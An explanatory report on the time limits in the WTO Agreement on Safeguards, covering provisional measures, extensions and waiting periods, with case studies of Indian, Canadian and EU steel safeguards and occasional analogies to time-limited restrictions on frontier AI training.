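# Time limits on WTO safeguard measures, and whether they could serve as a model for restrictions on frontier AI training

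## What a safeguard measure is and how its time limits fit together

A safeguard measure is a temporary tariff or quota that a country may put on a product when a surge of imports seriously harms the domestic industry that makes it. The rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), through which most of the world's governments agree on trade rules. They are set out in Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose rules the WTO took over, and in the WTO's 1994 *Agreement on Safeguards*. The 1994 agreement puts safeguards under an unusual number of time limits, which govern how long a measure may last, when the government must start to loosen it, when exporting countries may retaliate, and how long the government must wait before it protects the same product again.

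The limits may be useful outside trade. If governments restricted the training of the most capable AI models for a limited time, they would also have to decide how long the restriction could run before someone had to justify it again, and how to stop a government from ending it one week and reimposing it the next. WTO members have three decades of experience with the trade rules on these questions.

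### The promise and the exception

WTO members promise one another maximum tariffs. A country might promise never to charge more than 5 percent on imported bicycles. Trade lawyers call the promise a concession and the 5 percent a "bound" rate. Other members made promises in return, so the country can't simply raise the tariff to 30 percent when its bicycle makers get into trouble. Under Article XIX, however, if a surge in bicycle imports seriously injures those firms, the country may temporarily suspend the concession and charge 30 percent, without having to show that anyone traded unfairly.

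That last point separates a safeguard from an anti-dumping duty. Dumping means, roughly, selling abroad for less than at home, and an anti-dumping duty falls only on exports from the countries where investigators found it. A safeguard covers imports from every source (WTO, 2026), with one exception. The Agreement exempts developing countries that each supply no more than 3 percent of the importing country's imports of the product, provided that together they supply no more than 9 percent.

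A safeguard also has a final date, whereas a government may renew an anti-dumping duty as often as reviews allow. Under the WTO's separate Anti-Dumping Agreement, a duty lapses after five years unless a review finds that dumping and injury would probably continue or return. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, calls safeguards "honest protectionism" because the government accuses no one and admits that its industry is struggling to compete and needs temporary help.

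### What a government has to show

To invoke the exception, a government needs an investigation by a national authority, under procedures that the country published in advance. The authority has to give public notice, let importers and exporters present evidence and answer one another, and publish its reasons. The timetable can be tight. The EU opened a case on 23 November 2026, according to the WTO's *EU launches safeguard investigation into certain composite input materials* (2026). Interested parties had 21 days to return questionnaires, file written arguments and ask for a hearing, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *UE abre investigación de salvaguardia sobre materiales compuestos* (2026).

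The investigators must find that imports rose and that these imports are causing or threatening to cause serious injury to the domestic industry.

Imports may have risen in absolute terms or only relative to domestic production, so a country whose factories cut output by a third while imports held steady would pass this part of the test. Serious injury means "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry", and the authority has to look at sales, production, productivity, capacity utilization, profits and losses, employment, and the market share taken by imports. A threat of serious injury is enough if the injury is clearly imminent and the finding rests on facts rather than conjecture. The authority also needs objective evidence that the imports are causing the injury or threat, and it may not attribute to them damage from other simultaneous causes, such as a slump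 in demand. Article XIX itself adds that the surge must result from unforeseen developments. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* notes that the way the WTO's appeal judges interpreted the safeguard rules caused controversy.

A government that meets these conditions may restrict imports only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury and to help the industry adjust. If it chooses a quota, the quota should normally let in at least the average volume of the last three representative years. A typical safeguard quota therefore stops the surge without cutting imports below their earlier level.

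### Why the Agreement has time limits

Article XIX had no fixed time limit. It let a country suspend a trade commitment for as long as necessary to deal with the injury, and the country itself initially decided how long that was.

Governments seldom used this open-ended permission. La Estrella de Panamá recounts that some turned instead to "grey-area" measures, above all "voluntary" agreements in which an exporting country limited its own shipments, in sectors such as cars, steel and semiconductors. These agreements restricted only the supplier that the domestic industry was complaining about, and no international body reviewed them, whereas a safeguard had to apply to every supplier, including friendly ones, and gave them a claim to compensation. The exporters often went along because they expected worse if they refused, and because scarcity raised the price of what they could still sell.

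The 1994 Agreement dealt with both the open-ended permission and the private deals. Its stated aim, in the preamble, is to restore multilateral control over safeguards and eliminate measures that escape it. Article 11 bans voluntary export restraints, "orderly marketing arrangements" and similar measures, whether governments act alone or by agreement. A footnote extends the ban to export-price monitoring, compulsory import cartels and discretionary licensing schemes when they protect an industry. Governments also may not encourage companies to set up private equivalents.

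Members had four years from the Agreement's start to phase out existing grey-area measures, but each importing member could keep one until 31 December 1999 if the exporting country agreed. The annex lists only one such exception, the European Communities' arrangement with Japan on cars, off-road vehicles and light trucks. Existing Article XIX safeguards had to end within eight years of first being applied or five years of the Agreement's start, whichever came later.

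Banning the informal route made sense only if governments found the official one usable. To help with this, a rule bars retaliation during the first three years of a properly imposed safeguard. In exchange, governments accepted deadlines that Article XIX had not contained.

### The limits in one table

The Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995. It has no expiry date, according to the *Trade Guide* from the US Department of Commerce's International Trade Administration, but the measures that governments take under it do expire. In the table, a provisional measure is a safeguard that a government applies while the investigation is running, and a definitive measure is one that follows a finding of serious injury or the threat of it. Suspending concessions means withdrawing equivalent trade benefits from the country that imposed the safeguard, which most people would call retaliation.

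| What the limit governs | Length | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measure | 200 days at most, which count towards the first term and the overall total | 6 |
| First term | 4 years at most | 7.1 |
| Overall total, with any provisional period and extension | 8 years at most | 7.3 |
| Overall total for a developing-country member | 10 years at most | 9.2 |
| Progressive liberalization (loosening in steps) | At regular intervals, if the expected duration is over 1 year | 7.4 |
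| Mid-term review | By the halfway point, if the measure lasts more than 3 years | 7.4 |
| Quota that squeezes some suppliers harder than others | First term only, no extension | 5.2(b) |
| Exporters' window for suspending concessions | Up to 90 days after the measure starts, following 30 days of talks without agreement and 30 days' notice | 8.2 |
| Bar on suspending concessions | First 3 years, if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure conforms to the Agreement | 8.3 |
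| Waiting period before a new safeguard on the same product | As long as the old measure lasted, and at least 2 years | 7.5 |
| Waiting period for a developing-country member | Half as long as the old measure lasted, and at least 2 years | 9.2 |
| Repeat of a measure of 180 days or less | 1 year after the earlier one began, if the product has had no more than two safeguards in the previous 5 years | 7.6 |

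The numerical limits are maximums. Under Article 7.1, a government may keep a safeguard only for as long as it needs to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust, so a government that needs only two years of protection may not take four. When it notifies the WTO of a proposed measure, it must state the expected duration and, where the loosening rule applies, the timetable for loosening.

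Suppose a government puts a 30 percent tariff on bicycles on 1 January 2027, after a full investigation, and wants to keep it for as long as the rules allow. The first term ends on 31 December 2030 at the latest. The government has to lower the tariff in steps along the way, and it has to review the measure by the end of 2028 and, if appropriate, withdraw it or speed up the loosening. Exporting countries can't retaliate until the end of 2029, provided that bicycle imports rose in absolute terms and the tariff conforms to the Agreement. (If imports rose only relative to domestic production, the three-year shield falls away.)

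The government could extend the tariff until 31 December 2034 at the latest. For an extension, the authority must determine, through the same procedures as before, that the industry still needs protection, and it must have evidence that the industry is adjusting. The extended tariff can't be higher than it was at the end of 2030, and it should keep falling. After a full extension, the waiting period would be eight years, the same as the period of protection, so the government couldn't apply another safeguard to bicycles before 1 January 2043.

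A provisional tariff would change the dates but not the total time allowed. If the government had started with 200 days of provisional protection on 15 June 2026, the first term would end on 14 June 2030 and the eight years on 14 June 2034.

A developed country must wait at least as long as a measure lasted before applying another to the same product, so over the long run it can keep the product under safeguards for at most half of the time, with eight years on and eight off, or four and four. With one-year measures the share falls to a third, because the minimum wait is two years. A developing country can reach two thirds, with ten years on and five off. The eight-year ceiling alone would not prevent permanent protection through successive ordinary safeguards, but the ceiling and the waiting period together do.

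The loosening and retaliation rules apply while the measure is still in force. Each tariff cut makes the protection worth less to the domestic industry. Once the three-year bar on retaliation ends, the government may face retaliation for keeping the measure. The International Trade Administration describes compensation as compulsory for any safeguard that lasts beyond three years, but the Agreement only requires a government to try to maintain the overall balance of concessions. If talks fail, exporting countries may suspend concessions of their own.

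A government can keep a safeguard measure past its initial period only by justifying an extension. If its authority does nothing, the measure ends when that period expires.

### How often governments use safeguards

Safeguard investigations come in waves. WTO members opened 34 in 2002, the most for any year from 1995 to 2025. Opportimes, a business news site, reports 30 for 2019 and 23 for 2020. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations*, which uses a WTO spreadsheet, lists 4 for 2022, 12 for 2023, 16 for 2024 and 14 for 2025. Many investigations never lead to a measure. Governments opened 53 investigations in 2019 and 2020 but applied 12 safeguards in each of those years.

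New investigations jumped in 2026. The same post counted 21 by mid-June from the WTO's announcements, already more than in any of the previous four years and on pace for about 45 over twelve months. Madagascar opened four of them and Türkiye three. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which rarely use safeguards, also opened investigations. The products include rice, doors, tyres, soda ash and office paper. The post found no pattern in them, but said Chinese exports were surely part of the explanation.

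Five later notices bring the 2026 total to at least 26. The Philippines opened a case on pork on 9 October (WTO, *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork*, 2026), and South Africa opened one on float glass on 3 November (WTO, *South Africa notifies launch of safeguard investigation into certain non-wired float glass*, 2026). The other three are EU cases. One covers composite materials, another covers hybrid vehicles and opened on 30 October (WTO, *EU launches safeguard investigation on certain new hybrid vehicles*, 2026), and the third covers ingredients of PET, a common plastic, and opened on 6 November (European Commission, *Commission initiates safeguard investigation into imports of PET resin chemicals*, 2026). The United States may add another, because the US Trade Representative asked the US International Trade Commission on 13 July to investigate lamb imports (Global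 Trade Alert, *Initiation of a safeguard investigation into lamb meat imports*, 2026).

These notices don't cover most of the summer, so 26 is a minimum. The year has probably already passed the 2002 record, but the last overall count dates from mid-June.

The Committee on Safeguards, where WTO members question one another's measures, meets twice a year to review the safeguard actions that governments have notified since its last meeting. Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO members review safeguard actions, discuss proposals to suspend concessions* (2025) gives 30 products for the October 2025 meeting. Its *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* (2026) gives 38 for 27 April 2026, and the WTO reported 39 for 26 October 2026. Steel and other metals made up 10, 12 and 11 of these, respectively. The figures should not be added together or read as counts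 of new cases, because one product can come up at several meetings. Governments notify the committee when they open an investigation, again when they find injury, and again when they decide to apply or extend a measure.

Eighteen members sent notifications for the October 2026 meeting. Madagascar sent eight, South Africa five, Indonesia four, and Morocco and Türkiye three each. Together, these five members accounted for almost 60 percent of the actions under review. Switzerland said the agenda had 48 items on safeguard actions, a record for the committee. Governments were also restricting trade in other ways. In its November report on trade measures, the WTO (2026) counted 333 new restrictive or otherwise non-facilitating measures in the first half of 2026, compared with 300 in all of 2025.

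The sharpest exchange in October concerned safeguards that had already ended. The EU's safeguard on steel had expired, and in July 2026 the EU changed its tariff concessions on certain steel products. Japan told the committee that the change appeared to be an attempt to keep equivalent restrictions in place. Japan and Indonesia questioned whether the approach was consistent with the Agreement, while China and Australia objected to how restrictive the new measure was. Japan and South Korea raised similar concerns about the UK, which had also changed its steel concessions after its safeguard expired. The EU and the UK replied that their new measures were not safeguards. If they are right, none of the limits in the table applies to those measures, because the Agreement doesn't cover measures that a government takes under other parts of the GATT.

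## The 200-day provisional measure

The shortest limit in the table applies to tariffs that a government imposes before it has proved its case. Safeguard investigations take months, and imports can keep climbing the whole time. The EU's 2018 steel inquiry ran for 311 days from its opening to the final decision. Article 6 of the WTO agreement therefore lets a government charge a tariff first and finish the proof afterwards. If it takes longer than 200 days, the tariff lapses. A government that wanted to restrict AI training because of a danger it could not yet demonstrate would have much the same problem, since the danger could grow while it gathered evidence.

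### What Article 6 requires

A provisional tariff requires "critical circumstances", in which delay would cause damage that is difficult to repair, so a slow investigation alone is not enough. *Article 6, Provisional Measures* (Piérola-Castro, 2022), a chapter of a legal commentary on the Agreement, describes the damage as irreparable, which sounds stricter than the Agreement's wording.

The national authority must also reach a preliminary finding, based on clear evidence, that rising imports have seriously injured the domestic industry or threaten to do so. The Agreement doesn't define "clear evidence". It presumably means less evidence than the full finding requires, since otherwise the provisional stage would be pointless, but more than the suspicion that justifies opening a case.

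A government must notify the Committee on Safeguards before a provisional measure starts, and must begin consultations with exporting countries immediately after taking it. For a definitive safeguard, the consultations come before the measure. The committee has no power to block a provisional tariff.

The measure should be a tariff increase rather than a quota. The Agreement uses the word "should", so this is a strong preference and probably not a flat ban on quotas. A tariff is more practical because it can be refunded. If the full investigation doesn't find that imports caused or threatened serious injury, the government has to return the extra duties promptly, and it would have no way to return sales that exporters lost because a quota was full.

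The 200 days count towards the overall limits, so a government cannot protect an industry for longer by starting early. Article 6 allows no extension for complicated cases, and developing countries get no extra time at this stage.

The 200 days start when the provisional tariff takes effect, however, and the Agreement sets no deadline for the investigation itself. A government that investigates for four months before imposing the tariff has more than 300 days to prove its case, while one that imposes it almost at once has little more than 200. The table shows this difference in three steel cases, with day 1 as the first day the provisional tariff applied.

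| | India, flat steel | Canada, seven steel products | EU, 23 steel categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | 19 December 2024 | 10 October 2018 | 26 March 2018 |
| Day 1 | 21 April 2025 | 25 October 2018 | 19 July 2018 |
| Final findings | Day 118 (16 August 2025) | Day 161 (3 April 2019) | Day 197 (31 January 2019) |
| Day 200 | 6 November 2025 | 12 May 2019 | 3 February 2019 |
| Definitive measure starts | Day 254 (30 December 2025) | Day 201 (13 May 2019), for two products | Day 199 (2 February 2019) |
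| Days from opening to day 200 | 322 | 214 | 314 |

### India: 53 days without a duty

India missed the deadline. Its Directorate General of Trade Remedies published preliminary findings on flat steel (coils, sheets and plates) on 18 March 2025, and India notified the WTO on 27 March, 25 days before the duty began. AKİB, a Turkish exporters' association, passed the notice on to its members in *Hindistan / Alaşımlı ve Alaşımsız Yassı Çelik Ürünleri Korunma Önlemi* (2025), mainly to tell them that Turkish steel was exempt because it made up less than 3 percent of India's imports.

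The evidence of a surge was strong. Imports had risen 188 percent, from 2.3 million tonnes in the 2021–22 financial year to 6.6 million in the year to September 2024. The evidence of injury was more mixed. Indian mills' sales, capacity and production had grown, but their market share and profits had fallen, and their stocks and idle capacity had risen. To show critical circumstances, the investigators argued that the mills had already cut prices to keep customers but were still losing market share, and that further delay might lead the mills to close capacity and abandon planned investments.

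The notice's sentence on other possible causes of the injury seems to have been adapted from the EU's 2018 steel regulation. It closely matches a sentence there and refers to injury to "the Union producers", the standard term for EU companies in EU regulations, although the rest of the notice calls the Indian mills the domestic industry. The Indian finding may still be right. But a government has to give the committee its reasons without having to persuade anyone there, and an adapted text meets that requirement as well as an original one.

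India's Ministry of Finance, in *Notification No. 01/2025-Customs (SG)* (2025), imposed a 12 percent duty for 200 days, from 21 April to 6 November 2025. The investigators finished on 16 August, day 118, when they confirmed the injury and recommended a three-year duty.

The government then took another 136 days to act on the recommendation. *Notification No. 02/2025-Customs (SG)* (India's Ministry of Finance, 2025) imposed the definitive duty on 30 December and ruled out collecting duty for the period since the provisional duty lapsed. Flat steel therefore entered India free of safeguard duty for 53 days, from 7 November to 29 December.

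The ministry counted the three years from 21 April 2025, the first day of the provisional duty, so the definitive duty runs to 20 April 2028. The mills therefore lost 53 days of protection to the gap, a small loss of about 5 percent of the three years. Article 6 requires a government to count only the time during which the provisional measure applied, so India could probably have added those days at the end, but it didn't. The gap also let importers avoid the duty if they could hold a shipment until November and were willing to bet that the ministry would be late.

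### Canada: five products out of seven fail

On 10 October 2018, the Canadian government directed the Canadian International Trade Tribunal, an independent body that hears trade cases, to look into seven kinds of steel. Provisional surtaxes on all seven took effect fifteen days later, when the tribunal had barely started. The government had held public consultations in August, but almost all of the tribunal's inquiry had to fit within the 200 days.

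The tribunal reported on 3 April 2019. According to the Canada Gazette's *Surtax on the Importation of Certain Steel Goods Refund Order* (2019), the tribunal found that final safeguards were justified for heavy plate and stainless steel wire, but not for the other five products (reinforcing bar, energy tubular products, hot-rolled sheet, pre-painted steel and wire rod).

The Canadian Society of Customs Brokers pointed out that ministers then had only a few weeks to decide before the provisional duties expired. The Canadian Steel Producers Association asked them to ignore the tribunal and impose definitive duties on the five products, according to Mondaq's *Can Importers Get a Refund of Canadian Steel Safeguard Duties*. The ministers refused, and they had little choice, because the Agreement allows a definitive safeguard only after a finding of injury or threat of injury.

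The surtaxes on the five failed products ended on 28 April. *Safeguards on certain steel imports*, a page from Canada's border agency, explains that under Canadian law they ran for 200 days from the date of the government's order. Importers started paying only on 25 October, so the five products were under surtax for 186 days. For heavy plate and stainless steel wire, Canada counted the 200 days from the day the surtaxes took effect, which kept those surtaxes in place until 12 May, the day before the final safeguards began. The final safeguards were to last until October 2021, which fits a three-year term counted from the start of the provisional surtaxes.

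Canada refunded the surtaxes on the five failed products. It also refunded those on plate and wire from Colombia, South Korea, Panama and Peru, four countries it had left out of the final safeguards. The refund order dates from 9 May 2019, 36 days after the tribunal's report. Importers didn't have to apply, and the border agency aimed to process the refunds within 90 days. The Canada Gazette put the total at about 5.3 million Canadian dollars and described the refund as an obligation under the WTO. The government held no consultations on the order because it saw little room for choice.

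Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence that the provisional stage can correct a government's mistake. The government had judged that all seven products needed emergency protection, but an independent tribunal disagreed about most of them within the deadline. The government then refunded the duties despite the steel industry's objections.

On 26 April, two days before the surtaxes expired, Canada's finance department announced consultations on other ways to protect the same products, according to Bennett Jones' *Canada Ends Surtax on Certain Steel Imports* (2019), a law firm's note.

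### The EU: a definitive measure on day 199

The EU kept its provisional steel safeguard in place for nearly all of the 200 days allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1013* (2018) imposed the measure on 23 categories of steel for 200 calendar days from 19 July 2018. It was a tariff-rate quota, which admits a set volume of imports on existing terms and charges a higher duty on anything above it. The Commission based the quota on average imports in 2015 to 2017, scaled to 200 days, and charged 25 percent on imports above it. The measure exempted steel that was already on its way to the EU and could not be redirected.

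The Commission found a threat of serious injury, rather than existing injury, because the United States had put a 25 percent tariff on steel in March 2018 and exporters shut out of that market were likely to turn to Europe. The industry's profit margin had recovered from 2.2 percent in 2016 to 6.2 percent in 2017. The Commission admitted that it could not yet measure the full effect of the tariff.

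As evidence of urgency, the Commission cited a 26 percent rise in imports between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018, but this figure covers only the 18 of 23 categories in which imports rose. Across all 23, imports rose by 10 percent, and imports of metallic coated sheets, one of the largest categories, fell by 20 percent. The 10 percent rise still supports the Commission's case, but much less strongly.

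The later findings appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/159* (2019). By then the Commission had collected 452 replies to its questionnaires, up from 222 at the provisional stage, and had held 93 hearing sessions with 150 interested parties. Newer and corrected import figures changed which product categories were covered. Imports of bearing tubes and pipes rose 16 percent between 2013 and 2017 in the provisional figures, but fell 16 percent between 2013 and the year to June 2018 in the final ones. The Commission dropped that category and added four others in which imports had since increased. It kept the provisional duties that importers had paid on the products in the final list.

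The definitive measure took effect on 2 February 2019, day 199, leaving no gap after the provisional measure. (The table has the provisional measure ending on 3 February, while a statement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European Commission set to adopt definitive safeguard measures on imports on steel*, gives 4 February.) The Commission had published its plan and notified other WTO members on 4 January, day 170. A government planning a definitive safeguard has to leave time for consultations with exporters, so in practice it must finalize its case well before day 200. The EU set the new measure to expire on 30 June 2021, after a three-year term that included the provisional period.

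### Where the design breaks

In all three cases the investigators finished in time, and India's gap arose because a ministry delayed acting on a finished report. This suggests that 200 days can be enough for authorities with experience and staff, but three cases can't show that it is enough for a government without them. The EU, which has plenty of both, used 311 days in total. If the Commission had imposed its tariff as early in the process as Canada did, an investigation of that length would have overrun the limit by about three months. A government can give itself more time by imposing the tariff later, but waiting is harder to justify when the legal basis for the tariff is that delay would do lasting damage.

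The Agreement is also unclear about refunds when an investigation outlasts the provisional tariff. A government must refund the tariff if the investigation "does not determine" that imports caused or threatened serious injury. If the authority is still investigating on day 250, this could mean that the refund is due already, or only once the authority closes the case without such a finding. The investigation has no deadline, so the second reading would let a government keep importers' money for as long as the case stayed open.

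Refunds do not undo the harm, even when they work as well as they did in Canada. They go to the importers who paid the duty. A foreign mill that lost an order gets nothing, nor does a builder who paid more for domestic steel during the surtax. Domestic producers keep what they earned from higher prices. At a surtax of 25 percent, Canada's 5.3 million dollars corresponds to only about 21 million dollars' worth of steel. That figure excludes steel that never arrived because of the surtax, which may well have been the larger loss. A tariff high enough to stop all imports would raise no revenue and leave nothing to refund.

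India's duty exempted steel priced at or above set thresholds, which would have made the refund still less complete. The threshold for hot-rolled coil was 675 dollars a tonne. An importer who bought a tonne at 650 dollars paid 78 dollars in duty, 728 in all, so buying duty-free at 675 was cheaper. Exporters therefore had a reason to raise their prices to the threshold. If the investigators had later found no injury, the importer who paid 650 would have got the 78 dollars back, but the importer who paid 675 would have had no claim, because the extra 25 dollars had gone to the exporter.

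A mistaken provisional tariff therefore costs a government very little. It has to return revenue that it wouldn't otherwise have had, and its industry has had up to 200 days of protection. The quality of the final review therefore matters. In Canada, a tribunal separate from the ministers who had imposed the surtaxes upheld them for two of seven products. In the EU, the Commission reviewed its own provisional decision and upheld it for 22 of 23 categories. In India, the same directorate made both the preliminary and final findings and upheld all five product groups. Canada may have had the weakest case, since it acted before its investigation had properly begun. Still, authorities that review their own preliminary findings have a reason to confirm them, and Article 6 doesn't require a separate body to do the review.

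Other WTO members can't do much about a provisional measure before it expires, either. The Committee on Safeguards meets twice a year, so a provisional tariff may come before it only once. Disputes take far longer than 200 days. In January 2023, almost four years after the provisional stage of its steel safeguard had ended, the EU amended the safeguard in response to a WTO ruling (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/104*, 2023). A panel could still rule on an expired provisional measure, but by then the government would have refunded the duties or folded the measure into a definitive one.

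## The four-year term and the eight-year ceiling

A government can extend a definitive safeguard but not a provisional one. It sets an initial term of up to four years and can later extend the measure to a maximum of eight years from the first day of protection, if its authorities find that the industry still needs help. The EU extended its steel safeguard in 2021 and 2024, and the measure ended on 30 June 2026, 18 days short of eight years.

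### What an extension requires

Under Article 7.2 of the WTO Agreement on Safeguards, a government can extend a safeguard only if its national authority finds, using the same procedure as in the original case, that the measure is still necessary to prevent or remedy serious injury and that there is evidence the industry is adjusting. The government must also offer to consult the main exporting countries beforehand and send the Committee on Safeguards its evidence of adjustment.

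The importing country decides whether to extend a safeguard. The committee can ask for more information, but it can't refuse the extension. The US International Trade Administration says a safeguard may last up to eight years if the country using it "deems it necessary".

The Agreement does not define adjustment. Article 4 lists the factors an authority must examine when assessing serious injury, such as sales and employment, but there is no similar list for adjustment. The industry only has to be adjusting, so an authority need not find that the industry could cope with normal imports, or that it is much closer to coping than when the safeguard began. Closed plants, job cuts, new machines and new products could all count as adjustment.

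The four-year limit applies only to the first term, so a government that began with a two-year safeguard could extend it by six years in a single decision.

Developing-country members may keep a safeguard in place for up to ten years, two more than the normal ceiling. India and Indonesia, which both qualify, imposed 52 of the 213 safeguards that the WTO's *Safeguard Measures by Reporting Member* counts from 1995 to 2023. India's current duty on flat steel, whose first term ends in April 2028, could legally continue until about April 2035. Article 9.2 has no separate test for the two extra years, but the general rule that a safeguard may last only as long as necessary presumably still applies.

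A quota aimed at particular suppliers can't be extended beyond its first term. When a government divides a quota among supplying countries without their agreement, the shares normally follow each country's past sales. Article 5.2(b) allows a government to depart from those shares if imports from some countries have grown disproportionately. The government must first hold consultations under the committee's auspices and show the committee that its reasons are sound and the terms are fair to all suppliers. It can't use such a quota at all if it has found only a threat of injury. These restrictions probably exist because such quotas resemble the "voluntary" export limits that the Agreement abolished.

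### The EU steel safeguard from 2018 to 2026

The first term, counted from the start of the provisional measure on 19 July 2018, ended on 30 June 2021. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1029* (2021) added three years, to 30 June 2024, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1782* (2024) added another two.

The eight-year limit falls on 18 July 2026, because the 198 days of provisional protection count towards it. Without them, it would have fallen on 1 February 2027, eight years after the definitive measure began in February 2019. The Commission treated 30 June 2026 as the latest possible date, 18 days before the limit, probably because its quota years began on 1 July.

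Each extension began with a request from member states, 12 of them in January 2021 and 14 in January 2024. The Commission then spent four to five months investigating, compared with 311 days for the original case. In 2021 it received more than 150 questionnaire replies from steelmakers and over 160 submissions from interested parties. Only the Russian government asked for a hearing.

In 2021, the European Commission notified WTO members of the proposed extension on 11 June, and EU member states voted only a week later, on 18 June, according to *Extension of EU steel safeguard provides long-term safety-net for the EU* (2021), a statement from Eurofer, the European steelmakers' association. The Commission's regulation dates its sessions for cross-checking the steelmakers' data with the industry associations to 14 June, three days after the notice, though the check may have been a formality.

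In 2024 one party argued that a government may extend a safeguard only once, because Article 7.3 uses the word "extension" in the singular. The Commission answered that the article uses the phrase "any extension", which may suggest more than one, and that the EU's own safeguard law uses the plural. The second argument is weak, since EU law can't settle the meaning of a WTO treaty, and by the Commission's account no WTO ruling had settled it either. A one-extension rule might lead to longer safeguards, because a government with only one chance would have a reason to take all the remaining time at once. In 2021, for example, the EU could have extended its safeguard straight to 2026, with no new investigation in 2024.

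The 2024 extension also included a limit that comes close to a supplier-specific quota. Vietnam and Egypt began selling hot-rolled steel to the EU only in the second half of 2022, but by the end of 2023 they supplied more than 45 percent of the imports under the quota shared by countries without their own. The Commission responded by capping each country at 15 percent of that shared quota per quarter. The cap applies to every country in the shared quota, but Vietnam and Egypt prompted it and probably lost the most. The EU couldn't have used Article 5.2(b) against them, because the first term was over and the Commission had based the safeguard on a threat of injury.

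### Judging need when imports have fallen

Both times, the Commission extended the safeguard after a period in which imports had fallen. The table gives the main figures from its two investigations. (The import shares for 2021 and 2023 follow from its data on imports and consumption.)

| | 2021 extension | 2024 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | 2018 to 2020 | 2021 to 2023 |
| Volume of imports | Down 27% | Down 17% |
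| Imports' share of the EU market | 20.4% to 17.9% | 21.0% to 20.1% |
| EU steelmakers' profit margin | 5.7% to −3.7% | 9.4% to 0.3% |
| EU steelmakers' production capacity | Down 0.2% | Down 0.6% |
| EU steelmakers' employment | Down 6.0% | Down 0.6% |
| Time added | 3 years | 2 years |

In 2021 two groups representing steel buyers, the carmakers' association ACEA and the wind-power group WindEurope, called an extension of the steel safeguard unjustifiable. They argued that imports had fallen and steel prices had risen sharply, according to the metals-industry site metaljunction.

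The Commission replied that the test concerns what would happen if the safeguard ended, and it concluded both times that imports would rise and cause serious injury. The United States still had its 25 percent tariff, other countries were adding barriers, and the EU paid better prices than most markets. World steel capacity in 2023 exceeded production by more than 550 million tonnes, about four times what the EU consumed. A first safeguard requires a rise in imports, but the Commission stated in 2024 that an extension doesn't require any rise during the period under review.

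The Commission is right that falling imports alone can't show that a safeguard has become unnecessary, because a safeguard that works will hold imports down. But the same reasoning makes the test very hard to fail, since a government can cite rising imports as evidence that the industry still needs protection and falling imports as evidence that the protection is working. A government that had restricted AI training to prevent a disaster would face the same problem at renewal, because several years without one could mean either that the restriction had worked or that the danger had never been great.

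Some evidence from the steel case could help to tell these apart. The duty applied only to imports above the quota, so where quota went unused, the duty wasn't what kept steel out. A court record from a challenge to the 2021 extension in the EU's General Court, available on the free legal archive BAILII, puts the unused quota at about 11 million tonnes, or 36 percent of the total. Three quarters of the way through the 2023–24 safeguard year, importers had used only 47 percent of the available volume.

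The Commission answered that the total understated the pressure on particular quotas. Exporters filled an average of 21 quotas per quarter, and those quotas accounted for 32 percent of imports. That is good evidence for keeping the quotas that filled up, but much weaker evidence for keeping the others. The Commission did not assess injury for each category of steel because it treated them all as one product, but it did check flat products, long products and tubes separately. Tube makers had a profit margin of 5.6 percent in 2023, when the margin on flat products was close to zero. The Commission still kept the safeguard on tubes because output, sales and capacity use had fallen.

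The Commission also had to explain why the industry's finances had worsened. The profit margin fell by 6.1 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and while imports fell by 13 percent. The Commission mainly blamed imports, whose average market share was larger under the safeguard than in the years before it. In 2024 exporters and users pointed to energy and transport costs instead. The Commission agreed that energy costs had risen significantly, but it based its case on the injury that future imports would cause. Other costs may have caused much of the damage up to then, but under the Commission's reading of the test, this wouldn't have prevented an extension.

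The Commission's figure for imports' share of the EU market in 2023 looks wrong. It gave 21.5 percent, but its own tables show 20.1 percent. Both are above the 18.2 percent of 2017, the last full year before the safeguard, so the discrepancy doesn't change the argument.

### What the Commission accepted as adjustment

For the 2021 extension, the Commission cited job cuts, the closure of less efficient plants, new machinery, better products and cleaner production. One example was ArcelorMittal's decision to permanently close a furnace and steel plant in Kraków. The Commission also cited its own industrial strategies going back to 2013, which show what it wanted steelmakers to do rather than what they did.

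In 2024 it added more closures and investments, and the German steelmaker thyssenkrupp's announcement that it would cut about 2.5 million tonnes of capacity at its largest site. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks the steel industry, reported that EU capacity had fallen by 5.2 million tonnes between 2018 and 2023. That is a small reduction for an industry able to make about 230 million tonnes of the products under the safeguard.

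Several parties objected that most of these changes were about cutting carbon emissions and were made because EU environmental law required them. Some added that the companies hadn't carried out their plans yet. The Commission replied that an investment can serve several purposes, and that a cleaner plant is often more efficient. This is plausible for many investments, but it also means that steelmakers could help satisfy the test by pointing to work they would have had to do even without a safeguard.

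The Commission held that the industry had started adjusting before 2018, in response to the steel crisis of the mid-2010s, and argued that a surge in imports would have thwarted those efforts. That may be true, but it would mean that the safeguard allowed companies to continue adjustments they had already begun, and it leaves open how much the safeguard added. Article 7.2 doesn't require an authority to determine that contribution.

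In a briefing published by the legal directory Chambers (2026), the law firm Blomstein remarked in passing that the steel safeguards had failed to deliver structural adjustment and better competitiveness. This is a lawyer's summary, not an economic study. But the steelmakers didn't claim to be ready for protection to end. In Eurofer's *EU safeguard renewal crucial for steel market stability*, a statement on the 2024 extension, a spokesperson for the association pointed out that the safeguards would end in two years and asked for "a new, long-term solution".

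### How long safeguards last

It is unclear whether the steel case is typical, because there seems to be no readily available published count of how long safeguards last, how many governments extend them, or how many measures have reached or exceeded eight years. The WTO's table of 213 measures gives the year and the country but no end dates. The World Bank's *Temporary Trade Barriers Database* (Bown, Cieszkowsky and colleagues, 2020) covers 30 countries from the 1980s to 2024 and records the timing of each case and the resulting measure. A researcher could probably use it to work out durations for those countries.

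No count of extensions is available, but China, Japan and Australia voiced concern about "numerous extensions" at the Committee on Safeguards in October 2023, according to Freight News (2023). They gave no rate, and as large exporters they have an interest in shorter safeguards.

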